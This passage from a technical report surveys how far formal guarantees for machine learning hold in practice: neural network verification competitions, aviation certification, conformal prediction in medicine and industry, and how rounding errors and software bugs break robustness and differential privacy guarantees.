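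The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 queries, and the judges marked none of its results as incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of them had already written another verifier, but the project still suggests that a shortage of good software is no longer a major obstacle. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool meant to show what non-experts can achieve, settled 1,551 queries, although it gave 14 incorrect results.

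The networks vary enormously in size. These are some of the winner's results:

| Task | Parameters | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet photos | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, photos | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

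The collision-avoidance proofs typically took about two seconds. Most TinyImageNet proofs took 20 to 40 seconds, but the designers had already removed the images whose robustness a basic method could prove. On traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so nobody proved any of those networks robust around any sign.

The VGG16 result is impressive but easy to overstate, because it covered only 18 queries, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with more than a billion weights by splitting the work between two graphics processors, but the network had only one hidden layer. Depth is often the harder problem. When the researchers used interval bounds in parts of some small networks to save memory, the results were off by less than 6 in a four-layer network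 and by as much as 792 in a six-layer one.

The largest openly released language models have dozens of layers and about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The vision transformers in the competition use a mechanism called attention, as most language models do, but their designers gave them only two or three layers to make them easier to verify. These transformers classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. VaultGemma, a small language model by today's standards, has roughly 13,000 times as many parameters as they do. One competing tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That result needs checking, because Ladner and colleagues warn that this set of queries may not expose wrong answers, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

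Text models are also hard to verify because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A verifier with access only to the model's outputs may have to test every sequence. One with access to the model's internals might do better, but it needs a compact description of the inputs, such as a formal grammar, and few things that people want to ask a chatbot can be described that way.

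The competition includes a language task, but the networks in it have only about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network assigns the list to one of two classes, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The winner settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. The proofs do not cover the language model, so a rewording has no guarantee if the language model places it outside the verified region.

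### Aircraft

Aviation ought to be a good market for these methods because errors can be catastrophic, regulators approve systems before they fly, and many of the networks are small.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for drones. Its designers computed the best advice for every situation and stored it in a table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that even a heavily reduced version of the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres.

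Engineers can write useful properties for a neural network that has few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* counts about 50 safety properties that earlier researchers had verified. One is that a collision-avoidance system should not raise an alert when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The standard benchmark uses ten properties and 186 queries, which originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all the queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, which is also useful because engineers want verifiers to find faults.

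Each property concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of them. Genin and colleagues list this cumulative effect among the main difficulties. The networks are also early prototypes. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, as a future system. The networks have had more use as test material. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, for instance, uses them to teach customers how to verify a network with the company's commercial software.

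*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021) describes a more direct industrial test. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied a verifier called Venus to two of Boeing's neural network-based systems, looking for the conditions under which they operate safely and for counterexamples where safety could not be guaranteed. The work is listed on the tools portal of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The researchers concluded that verification can be applied to such systems, but neither system is known to have entered service.

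Airbus engineers have also studied whether verification is practical for surrogate models, which are networks that replace slow engineering simulations. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) go further and report checking a model with 105.8 million parameters on logistics problems involving Airbus's Beluga cargo aircraft. They report proving it stable on four problems out of ten and finding counterexamples for the other six, in 2.6 seconds on average. They do not report that Airbus uses the model, and another of their results casts doubt on the method. For one network that classifies digits, the share of images proved robust rises from 18% to 78% as the allowed change grows from 0.01 to 0.08. That should be impossible, because a proof for a larger region also covers every smaller region inside it.

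Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, has contributed to VNN-COMP its own networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last from sensor readings taken during flight. Some properties require that small changes in the readings change the estimate only slightly, and others require the estimate to move in the right direction or stay within an expected range. Several tools settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. Ladner and colleagues present these networks as a realistic case for future avionics, so they are not evidence of a deployed guarantee either. Aerospace companies publish little about their products, so an unpublished deployment is possible, but a company that had won approval for a verified network would have good reason to advertise it.

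### Choosing what to prove

Most proofs about image networks concern tiny changes to pixels, because the set of such changes is easy to define mathematically. These changes matter if someone deliberately attacks the system, but few firms plan for that. The more common hazards for a camera are fog, glare, dirt on the lens and objects that were missing from the training data. These are harder to define, and nobody has an exact formula for, say, the set of all foggy photographs of a stop sign.

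Some benchmarks come closer to real hazards. One tests whether networks that recognise indoor objects from a robot's camera give the same answer when the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of 100 such queries, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a moving robot's camera would normally shake. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the winner proved 64 of its 72 queries. The generator allows larger and more natural changes, but the proofs are relevant only to the extent that the generated images are realistic.

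Aerospace engineers often describe the operating domain, meaning the conditions a system is designed for, by giving each sensor reading a minimum and a maximum. The resulting box contains every combination of values in those ranges. Liu explains in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that this treats the inputs as independent when many of them are strongly correlated. The verifier then finds counterexamples that could never occur in flight.

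Suppose a drone flies at up to 20 kilometres and its network takes altitude and air temperature as inputs. In a standard atmosphere, the air is 15 °C at sea level, cools to about −56 °C at 11 kilometres and stays there up to 20 kilometres. A box containing every combination of the two ranges includes 15 °C air at 20 kilometres. If the network fails on that input, the verifier will report a counterexample, and engineers may waste weeks trying to correct a harmless fault.

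Liu, who works at Collins Aerospace, proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every observed point. In the drone example, the hull is a triangle with corners at sea level, 11 kilometres and 20 kilometres. It excludes the warm air at 20 kilometres and covers less than a quarter of the box. A hull has straight edges, so linear inequalities can describe it, and leading verifiers accept these directly. Liu reports that the approach was effective on industrial-scale aerospace networks, but does not say that any of these networks entered service.

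A convex hull is still an approximation, and it can include unrealistic conditions or leave out real ones. The drone's triangle includes air at −21 °C at 10 kilometres, about 30 degrees warmer than the standard atmosphere at that height, because this point lies halfway between two real ones. If the data contain no flights in unusually hot weather, the hull will exclude such weather and a proof will not cover it. Engineers therefore have to choose between false alarms and gaps in the guarantee, and that choice depends more on their knowledge of the aircraft than on the verifier.

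### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on certifying machine-learning systems. According to Christensen and colleagues, it requires applicants to give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it behaves stably throughout the operating domain, including in rare cases. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives.

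These demands could make proofs valuable. Liu describes formal verification as a promising way to comply with the new guidance, and in 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on using formal methods for this purpose. But a company cannot yet be sure that a proof will be enough. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* (2026) notes that EASA requires applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the operating domain, although there is no standard engineering method for doing so. The FAA has issued initial guidance for future certification, and a joint European and American working group is still preparing a technical standard, AS6983.

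The incentive to verify a network also depends on how dangerous a failure would be. Aviation rules sort software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Researchers have shown that some machine-learning systems, such as one that reads runway signs, can fit the conventional approval process up to level C, so their developers have less need for a proof about the network. At levels A and B, where a proof would be worth most, the conventional methods are insufficient and no replacement has been agreed on.

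Christensen and colleagues offer a way to meet EASA's demand without solving the general verification problem. Their Safety Net combines a network with a small table of corrections. Before deployment, engineers run the network on every point of a grid that covers the operating domain and compare its advice with that of the original table. They store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system checks the stored corrections first and runs the network only if it finds none.

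The networks in the best designs matched the table on at least 97% of the grid, and corrections covered the rest. For a simplified horizontal collision-avoidance system, the networks and corrections together reproduced the table exactly with almost a thousandfold less storage. An earlier version used verifiers to check 304,000 small boxes of inputs instead of single points, so its guarantee also covered the inputs between grid points. The newer version lacks that guarantee, but any engineer can understand and repeat its check.

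The method needs a complete table of correct answers and few enough inputs to try every combination on the grid. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones, so moving to them would be a large step even within collision avoidance. A network that detects runways in camera images has no table of correct answers to compare with.

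## Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with a network of any size, because it needs only the network's outputs and some past cases with known answers. It proves how often its prediction sets contain the truth, but nothing about a particular answer. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes an "explosion of interest" among statisticians and machine-learning researchers over the last ten years or so.

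### From past errors to prediction sets

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some cases with known answers out of training and uses them for calibration. Suppose a clinic has a model that looks at a photo of a skin condition and gives each possible diagnosis a probability. The clinic also has 99 photos with confirmed diagnoses that the model never saw in training, and it wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The recipe that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* works like this:

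1. For each of the 99 photos, the program computes a score that is high when the model did badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the threshold. If the position is not a whole number, it rounds up.
3. For a new photo, it computes the score that each diagnosis would have if it were the correct one. The prediction set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

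If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a photo 45% for psoriasis, 30% for melanoma, 20% for eczema and 5% for ringworm, the set contains the first three. A photo with 97% for psoriasis gets a set containing only psoriasis. When the answer is a number, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error in 99 past sales forecasts is 12 units, each new forecast becomes an interval from 12 units below it to 12 units above.

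The coverage guarantee follows from ranking the score of the new photo's true diagnosis among the 99 old scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. The set excludes the true diagnosis only when that rank is 91st to 100th, which has a probability of 10/100, so coverage is exactly 90%. With other numbers of calibration cases, rounding up can raise coverage slightly above the target, but without ties the excess is never more than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases.

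The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the sets are then useless. With ten possible diagnoses, for example, each would have a 90% chance of being in the set, so the average set would contain nine of them.

The proof requires exchangeability, because without it the new score's rank is no longer equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. If the clinic opens a branch that sees harder cases, the new scores will tend to be higher than the old ones. If, say, 25% of them exceed the threshold instead of 10%, coverage at the branch will be 75% instead of 90%, and the clinic won't be able to detect the drop from the prediction sets alone.

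Conformal prediction is a good test of whether lost performance explains why companies avoid formal guarantees, because the split version leaves the model unchanged. By contrast, private training left VaultGemma about five years behind models trained without privacy, and certified training lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by more than ten percentage points. *Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the split method "lightweight" because it requires no retraining. Calibration takes a few lines of code and one run of the model per past case, and the clinic can still show its doctors the model's best guess next to the set. The main drawback is that the clinic can't use the 99 calibration photos for training. If companies hardly use even this method, lost performance cannot be the whole explanation.

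### What an average leaves out

The chosen coverage rate is an average over everyone. If coverage is 94% for nine-tenths of a clinic's patients and 54% for the rest, the average is 90%, so a 90% guarantee is met. The second group might be people with dark skin, if the training photos showed few of them.

A doctor would prefer a 90% guarantee for the patient in the room. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that no useful method can provide this for every possible population when the inputs vary continuously, as blood pressure does. If the outcome being predicted is a number, any method that did so would have to give an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time. This is because the calibration data almost certainly contain nobody with exactly this patient's measurements. There could be a population in which the very few people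 with these measurements all have some extreme outcome, and a sample from it would look just like the clinic's data. A method that must also work for that population has to include that extreme outcome in its interval, and the same argument applies to every other outcome.

People often overlook that split conformal prediction does not measure the uncertainty of individual predictions. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that describe it as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty.

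An accurate model can meet its target while giving almost no warning about the difficult cases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested a standard conformal method on images of organs from CT scans. The method met its overall target, but only 10 of the 17,778 test images got a set with more than one organ, and coverage fell short for some kinds of image. Sets can also be too large to act on when the model is weak or the target is very high. At a target of 99%, a clinic with fewer than 99 calibration cases has to put every diagnosis in every set, because the position in step 2 lies beyond the end of the list.

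The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the clinic could have drawn, and the clinic has only one. With 99 cases, the clinic's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give less than 85%. With only nine cases, 13% of calibration sets give less than 80%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for any number of cases may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few. A cautious clinic could use the 95th smallest of its 99 scores as the threshold instead of the 90th, which would give it at least a 97% chance of 90% coverage or more. This figure requires the cases to be independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

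Coverage also counts all mistakes equally, though some are much worse than others. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, give the example of a melanoma patient sent to routine follow-up. Their program penalizes harm when choosing prediction sets and actions. On existing chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, this reduced severe errors from 4.68% to 0.54%. They also tested whether the data could support a guaranteed limit on severe errors. The data supported a 5% limit for the chest X-rays and for a collection of skin images overall, but not for squamous-cell carcinoma, which was rare. They could not certify any of the systems at a 1% limit.

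Guarantees about error rates are difficult to establish for rare diseases because there are so few cases. Even if a system makes no severe errors, a simple test needs 59 severe cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

For open-ended outputs, someone also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. A conformal method for X-ray reports can produce a set of drafts that includes an acceptable one at a chosen rate. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) criticises the usual automatic check, which compares each draft with a radiologist's original report. The check can penalise a draft for a correct finding that the radiologist left out, and it gives trivial and dangerous discrepancies the same weight. The researchers instead had radiologists judge the drafts against the images.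 The guarantee holds under either definition of acceptable, but only the one based on radiologists' judgements comes close to what a hospital would want.

### Repairs and their assumptions

Researchers have found ways around some of these limits, and each needs an assumption or information that the basic method does not.

Group-wise calibration deals with uneven coverage by computing a separate threshold for each group. In the earlier example, it would raise coverage from 54% to at least 90%, usually by giving those patients larger sets. The clinic has to choose the groups in advance, know which group each new patient belongs to, and have enough calibration cases from each. If only eight of its 99 cases come from one group, every set for that group must contain every diagnosis. Many lenders could not use the method to equalise coverage by race, because they don't have data on race.

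Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose 20% of the calibration patients were over 70, but 40% of the new ones are. When the program computes the threshold, it can count each older calibration patient as 0.4/0.2 = 2 people and each younger one as 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This restores the guarantee if only age has changed and the weights are right. The guarantee fails if the link between symptoms and diagnosis has also changed, for example because a new disease causes the same rash. Weights are also much harder to estimate for photographs than for two age groups.

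Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as answers come in. The best known, by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, starts from an allowed error rate α and updates it after each prediction:

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − miss).

Here the target error rate is 10%, "miss" is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises α by 0.001. The changes cancel out when one set in ten misses, so long-run coverage approaches 90% for any sequence of data.

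The operator has to learn the true answer soon after each prediction. A power company can check its demand forecast the next day, but a hospital may wait five years to learn whether a cancer has returned. The guarantee is also only an average over time, so coverage of 95% in normal months and 45% during a crisis lasting a tenth of the period would satisfy a 90% guarantee. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, expect the method to give efficient sets only when the data depart moderately from exchangeability, as in a slow drift.

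### Who uses it

*Applications of Conformal Regression on Real-world Industrial Use Cases* (Uddin and Löfström, 2023) is one of the most detailed accounts from inside a company. The company is Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of chainsaws and robotic lawnmowers, where Uddin worked as a data scientist. The paper describes two experiments with the free Python packages MAPIE and Crepes, and calls industrial applications of conformal regression "rare".

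The first experiment forecast how many shipping containers Husqvarna would need each week on one route from Asia. The data covered 2017 to 2021, and demand had been rising since the beginning of 2021. The researchers used a time-series method that does not require exchangeability and set a coverage target of 99%. Actual coverage was 80%, or 90% when the program updated its errors as new weeks came in. Even with these updates, the prediction intervals missed actual demand ten times as often as a planner relying on the 99% target would expect.

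The second experiment predicted the weight of plastic lawnmower parts from factory measurements such as temperature and pressure, using data from 3,438 production cycles. Every method reached its 95% target. But the weight of a part may vary by at most 0.29%, and the researchers could not say whether the intervals were narrow enough to be useful.

Uddin and Löfström do not report that Husqvarna went on to use either system. Their main complaints are about scarce and poor data. They also found the tools too immature for industrial use, since developers had built most of them for academic purposes. Engineers needed more tutorials and features such as a way to account for holidays. Conformal prediction takes little effort to add to an existing model, but the logistics staff in the container case had no statistical forecast and had been planning from past figures and conversations with colleagues.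 Uddin and Löfström also note that if the basic forecast is poor, it is hard to justify spending time measuring its uncertainty.

This is one company's experience from 2023 and does not show how common the method is, but it fits the view that lost performance is not the main obstacle. By then, Amazon's Fortuna package and the forecasting library NeuralProphet offered conformal methods, so a company could use one without installing a specialised package such as MAPIE. Counting MAPIE downloads would miss these users, and automated downloads would inflate the total.

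Nguyen and colleagues are more positive. They write that the drug company AstraZeneca has successfully deployed conformal prediction and a related method to reduce the number of compounds it tests in the laboratory. They also report that the *Washington Post* has used conformal prediction to forecast ranges of likely results in US elections, and that it underpins an anomaly-detection framework in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They describe its use in automated weeding only as promising, and in breast cancer risk assessment as ongoing work.

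Vovk and Alex Gammerman, who helped create the method, co-wrote this account, and it cites limited evidence. Its source for AstraZeneca is a 2017 research article that Gammerman co-wrote, and its source for the *Post* is a technical report on the 2020 presidential election. It cites no source for Microsoft. It also gives no coverage rates for any of these systems, so a reader can't tell whether they meet this report's definition of a deployed guarantee.

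Conformal prediction makes sense for drug discovery and election-night forecasting. A drug company makes predictions about thousands of compounds, can check some of them in the laboratory, and saves money on every test it avoids. On election night, a newspaper can use the counties that have already reported as calibration data for the rest, and it soon learns how accurate its predictions were. But exchangeability is doubtful in both cases, because chemists keep moving on to new kinds of molecules and the counties that report first may vote differently from those that report last.

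In medicine, research has grown faster than documented use. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* reports that a literature search in April 2021 found only 14 clinically relevant papers, excluding drug discovery and image analysis. There are now many more studies, but those by Li and Yu and others typically test the method on existing images, not on patients awaiting a diagnosis.

All these accounts come from people who chose to work with conformal prediction. Interviews at companies that do not use it, like those Garrido and colleagues conducted on differential privacy, would be better evidence of what prevents its adoption.

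### Acting on a set

A prediction set is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports somewhat encouraging results from four cancer classification tasks. When a model's best guess was wrong, the conformal set still contained the right answer 79.7% of the time. One patient's set contained three possible tumour types, which showed that the doctors needed another laboratory test before choosing a treatment. But larger sets are more likely to contain the right answer, and a set of every possible answer always does, so the 79.7% figure means little without the sizes of the sets.

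Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set does not show how likely each of its members is. In the skin example, melanoma is in the set whether its probability is 16% or 60%, although a doctor might treat those two patients very differently. Reliable probabilities would let the doctor weigh the risk of a missed melanoma against the drawbacks of an unnecessary biopsy. With only a set, the doctor needs some other rule. One is to prepare for the worst diagnosis in the set, which suits very cautious people but could lead to many biopsies. Another is to act on the most likely diagnosis. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) notes that committing to one action can work well on average when the model is reliable, but can lead to catastrophic errors when the model misjudges rare events.

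Neural networks often give unreliable probabilities, though, which is one reason people turned to conformal prediction in the first place.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues paid 600 members of the public to identify objects in photos, emotions in Reddit comments or types of name in Wikipedia sentences. Some got no help, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set with the same coverage. People shown conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks, probably because the sets were smaller on average and their size showed how certain the model was. These participants were not consistently faster.

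On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who saw three answers and 67.2% for the model's best guess. The model was also more accurate than the assisted participants on the Wikipedia task, so using its best guess alone would have been the most accurate option on two of the three tasks. The trial had no group that saw only the model's best guess. That comparison matters most to a company because most software shows only the best guess.

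*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw conformal sets with people who saw only the model's best guess. On easy images, those with conformal sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less. The sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's usual data, especially when the sets were small. But if the calibration data contained no such images, the coverage guarantee did not apply to them, so the sets may have helped most on images outside the guarantee.

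A second set of trials casts doubt on group-wise calibration. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) measured how much prediction sets improved people's accuracy on different groups of cases. Ordinary conformal sets helped more with some groups than others, and equalising coverage across groups widened the gap. Equal coverage requires larger sets for groups that are hard for the model and smaller sets for easy ones, but people choose less accurately from larger sets. The researchers recommend equalising average set size instead, which would mean accepting unequal coverage.

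## How a proved guarantee can fail in the running system

A conformal predictor can lose its coverage when the patient population changes. A guarantee can also fail when nothing outside the computer has changed, because the theorem is about a mathematical object, and the program people use may calculate differently from that object or contain a programming mistake. When an outside auditor certifies a system, the certificate may cover only test data that the developer had already seen.

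### Rounding

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In the 64-bit version, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ because there is no room for the last digit. A computer working from left to right therefore gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. With 32-bit numbers, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and fast chips split this work among many processors. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and it can vary from run to run. Because the chip rounds each sum, changing the order can slightly change the network's output for the same input, and none of these outputs is guaranteed to match the exact calculation in the proof.

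*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier whose bounds always contain the network's exact output, computed without rounding, may not have bounds that contain every output the deployed network can produce. Many verifiers handle rounding carefully, but only to guarantee that their bounds contain the exact output. Interval bound propagation is reliable for a deployed network if it uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as that network. If the order is unknown or varies, the bounds can miss a possible output.

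To test existing verifiers, the researchers built networks that work normally in some computing environments and fail in others. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. None of the ten verifier set-ups detected the fault that depended on precision. For faults that depended on the order of additions, all ten detected the easiest, four detected a harder one and none detected the hardest. The hardest fault did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so missing it is the least worrying of the verifiers' failures.

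Szász and colleagues do not propose a fix, and they expect a reliable verifier to need strong assumptions about where the network will run. An operator could keep the order of operations constant, but would probably lose some speed and would have to repeat the proof after changing chips or libraries.

### Certificates for ordinary and altered networks

Those networks were sabotaged on purpose. Research on a faster kind of certificate gives a better idea of how much such faults matter for ordinary networks. It uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how quickly a network's outputs can change. If an image changes by a distance r, the winning class's lead over any other class shrinks by at most L × r. The certifier approves the answer if

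lead > L × r.

With a lead of 2, an L of 5 and an r of 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the answer stays the same. The check takes milliseconds, but the certifier will approve answers that are not robust if its value for L is too small.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a robustness certifier and proved its code correct. They also found three flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. A safeguard against dividing by zero could make the Lipschitz bound L too small, rounding could turn a tiny L into zero, and a faulty comparison approved any output that gave every class the same score. For one specially altered model, the earlier certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found permitted changes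 that altered the model's answer for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The flaws made little difference on a digit-reading network trained in the normal way, where the old program certified 95.76% of the test images and the new one 95.74%. But with the new program, computing L took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for one that classifies CIFAR-10 photos, and the certifier handles only simple networks. The researchers also cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes roughly ten times as much work as writing it.

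Their proof still treats the network's own arithmetic as exact. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates caused by this. In ordinary networks, Murray found them only when r was about two millionths or less, and found none at the usual values of 0.14 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights of a digit network in a way that barely changed its accuracy, and 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in a similar way, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

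Murray repairs the check by adding E, a limit on how much rounding can affect the lead:

lead > L × r + E.

How many images the certifier approves after the repair depends on the number format. With 64-bit numbers, it approves as many as before. With 32-bit numbers, the share of images both certified and correctly classified falls from 95.40% to 95.17% for digits, but from 35.95% to 16.96% for CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors in a more precise run before deployment raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. With 16-bit numbers, E is so large that the certifier approves nothing. Large language models usually run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the repair would not work for them as it stands.

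Murray used AI tools to help develop a machine-checked proof of the new method. But the certifier that applies the method is a Python program of about 2,000 lines with no such proof. Murray checked part of it by confirming that it reproduces the earlier certifier's results.

### Errors in privacy software

Differential privacy has its own problem with rounding, because a computer can generate only certain noise values. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) credits Mironov with first exposing the problem, in 2012. Suppose a crude computer could add noise only in multiples of 0.7. A true count of 5 might become 5.7 or 6.4, and a true count of 6 might become 5.3 or 6.7, but no published figure could come from both. Anyone who knew how the computer worked could tell which count was true, whatever the value of ε. On real computers the gaps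 are in the last few digits, but they break the guarantee in the same way.

One repair for counts is to draw whole-number noise, so that counts of 5 and 6 can produce the same published figures. At ε = 1, the typical error is slightly smaller than with ordinary Laplace noise. Google's library also uses discrete noise and rounds it to a fixed step. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) notes that engineers have to choose the step in advance and that the approach does not extend easily to some other mechanisms. Jin and colleagues found that the time a computer takes to generate one kind of discrete noise can also reveal information, according to *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026).

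These problems have appeared in one of the largest deployments of differential privacy. Since 2016 Apple has said that differential privacy protects the analytics it collects from devices, including health-related reports and the websites people visit in Safari. It has not published the code that adds the noise. *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework* (Chourasia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined the software on Apple's computers. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* reports that the audit found several vulnerabilities caused by limited precision, 14 years after Mironov's warning.

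Ordinary programming mistakes can do as much damage. If a program doubles a count but still declares a sensitivity of 1, it adds half the necessary noise, and the true ε is twice the stated one. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 violations of this general kind from an audit of 12 open-source libraries. In MOSTLY AI's software for generating artificial data, two steps could each use the full ε on the same column while the program counted it once. IBM's Diffprivlib used only one end of a variable's range to calculate a sensitivity. Opacus, a library for private training, used the exact number of training examples, which its own definition of privacy treats as secret, although someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

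The audit found no violations in several other libraries, including OpenDP and JAX Privacy, the software behind VaultGemma, but this does not prove that those libraries are correct. The researchers also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the libraries that failed may have more.

Their test runs the software on two small datasets that differ by one record and reuses the same noise in the second run. Any other difference between the runs can reveal a leak, and the test also checks whether the inputs to the noise step changed by more than the declared sensitivity allows. The test takes little effort because developers annotate a library once and can then run it whenever they change the code. A company could get stronger assurance from a library that permits only approved components, but it might have to rewrite much of its existing data software. Programming languages that prove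 privacy automatically offer even stronger assurance, but Cebere and colleagues report that these languages have seen little practical use because they are hard to learn and to combine with other software.

### Shuffled batches

In private training, many engineers knowingly break an assumption of the theorem. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the program decides independently, at every step, whether to include each example. Not knowing which examples were used makes an attacker's task harder, so the training needs less noise. But many large implementations shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches, so each example appears exactly once per pass.

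Shuffling is faster than independent sampling, which requires the computer to fetch examples from all over a huge dataset and produces batches of varying size, which modern hardware handles poorly. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) describes it as common practice to shuffle the data but report ε as if the sampling had been independent, and it mentions no known use of independent sampling on a massive dataset. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026) still said that many large implementations favoured shuffling.

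*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that the two methods can give substantially different protection. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) then reported attacks on models trained on shuffled data, which found leakage of up to four times the stated ε. In one test with a stated ε of 1 and batches of 100 examples, the true ε was at least 3.46. At that value, the limit on how much an output's probability can change is a factor of about 32, instead of 2.7. With batches of 1,000, the attack found no leakage beyond the stated guarantee.

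Annamalai and colleagues say that the gaps often appear only with small batches and strong attackers. Private training works best with large batches, so the practical danger may be modest, but nobody has proved that the published ε holds for the program that ran. A developer can sample as the theorem requires and accept slower training. Reporting the correct ε for shuffled data is harder because nobody knows how to calculate it tightly. Gboard's algorithm, DP-FTRL, avoids the problem.

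### Audits that a bad model can pass

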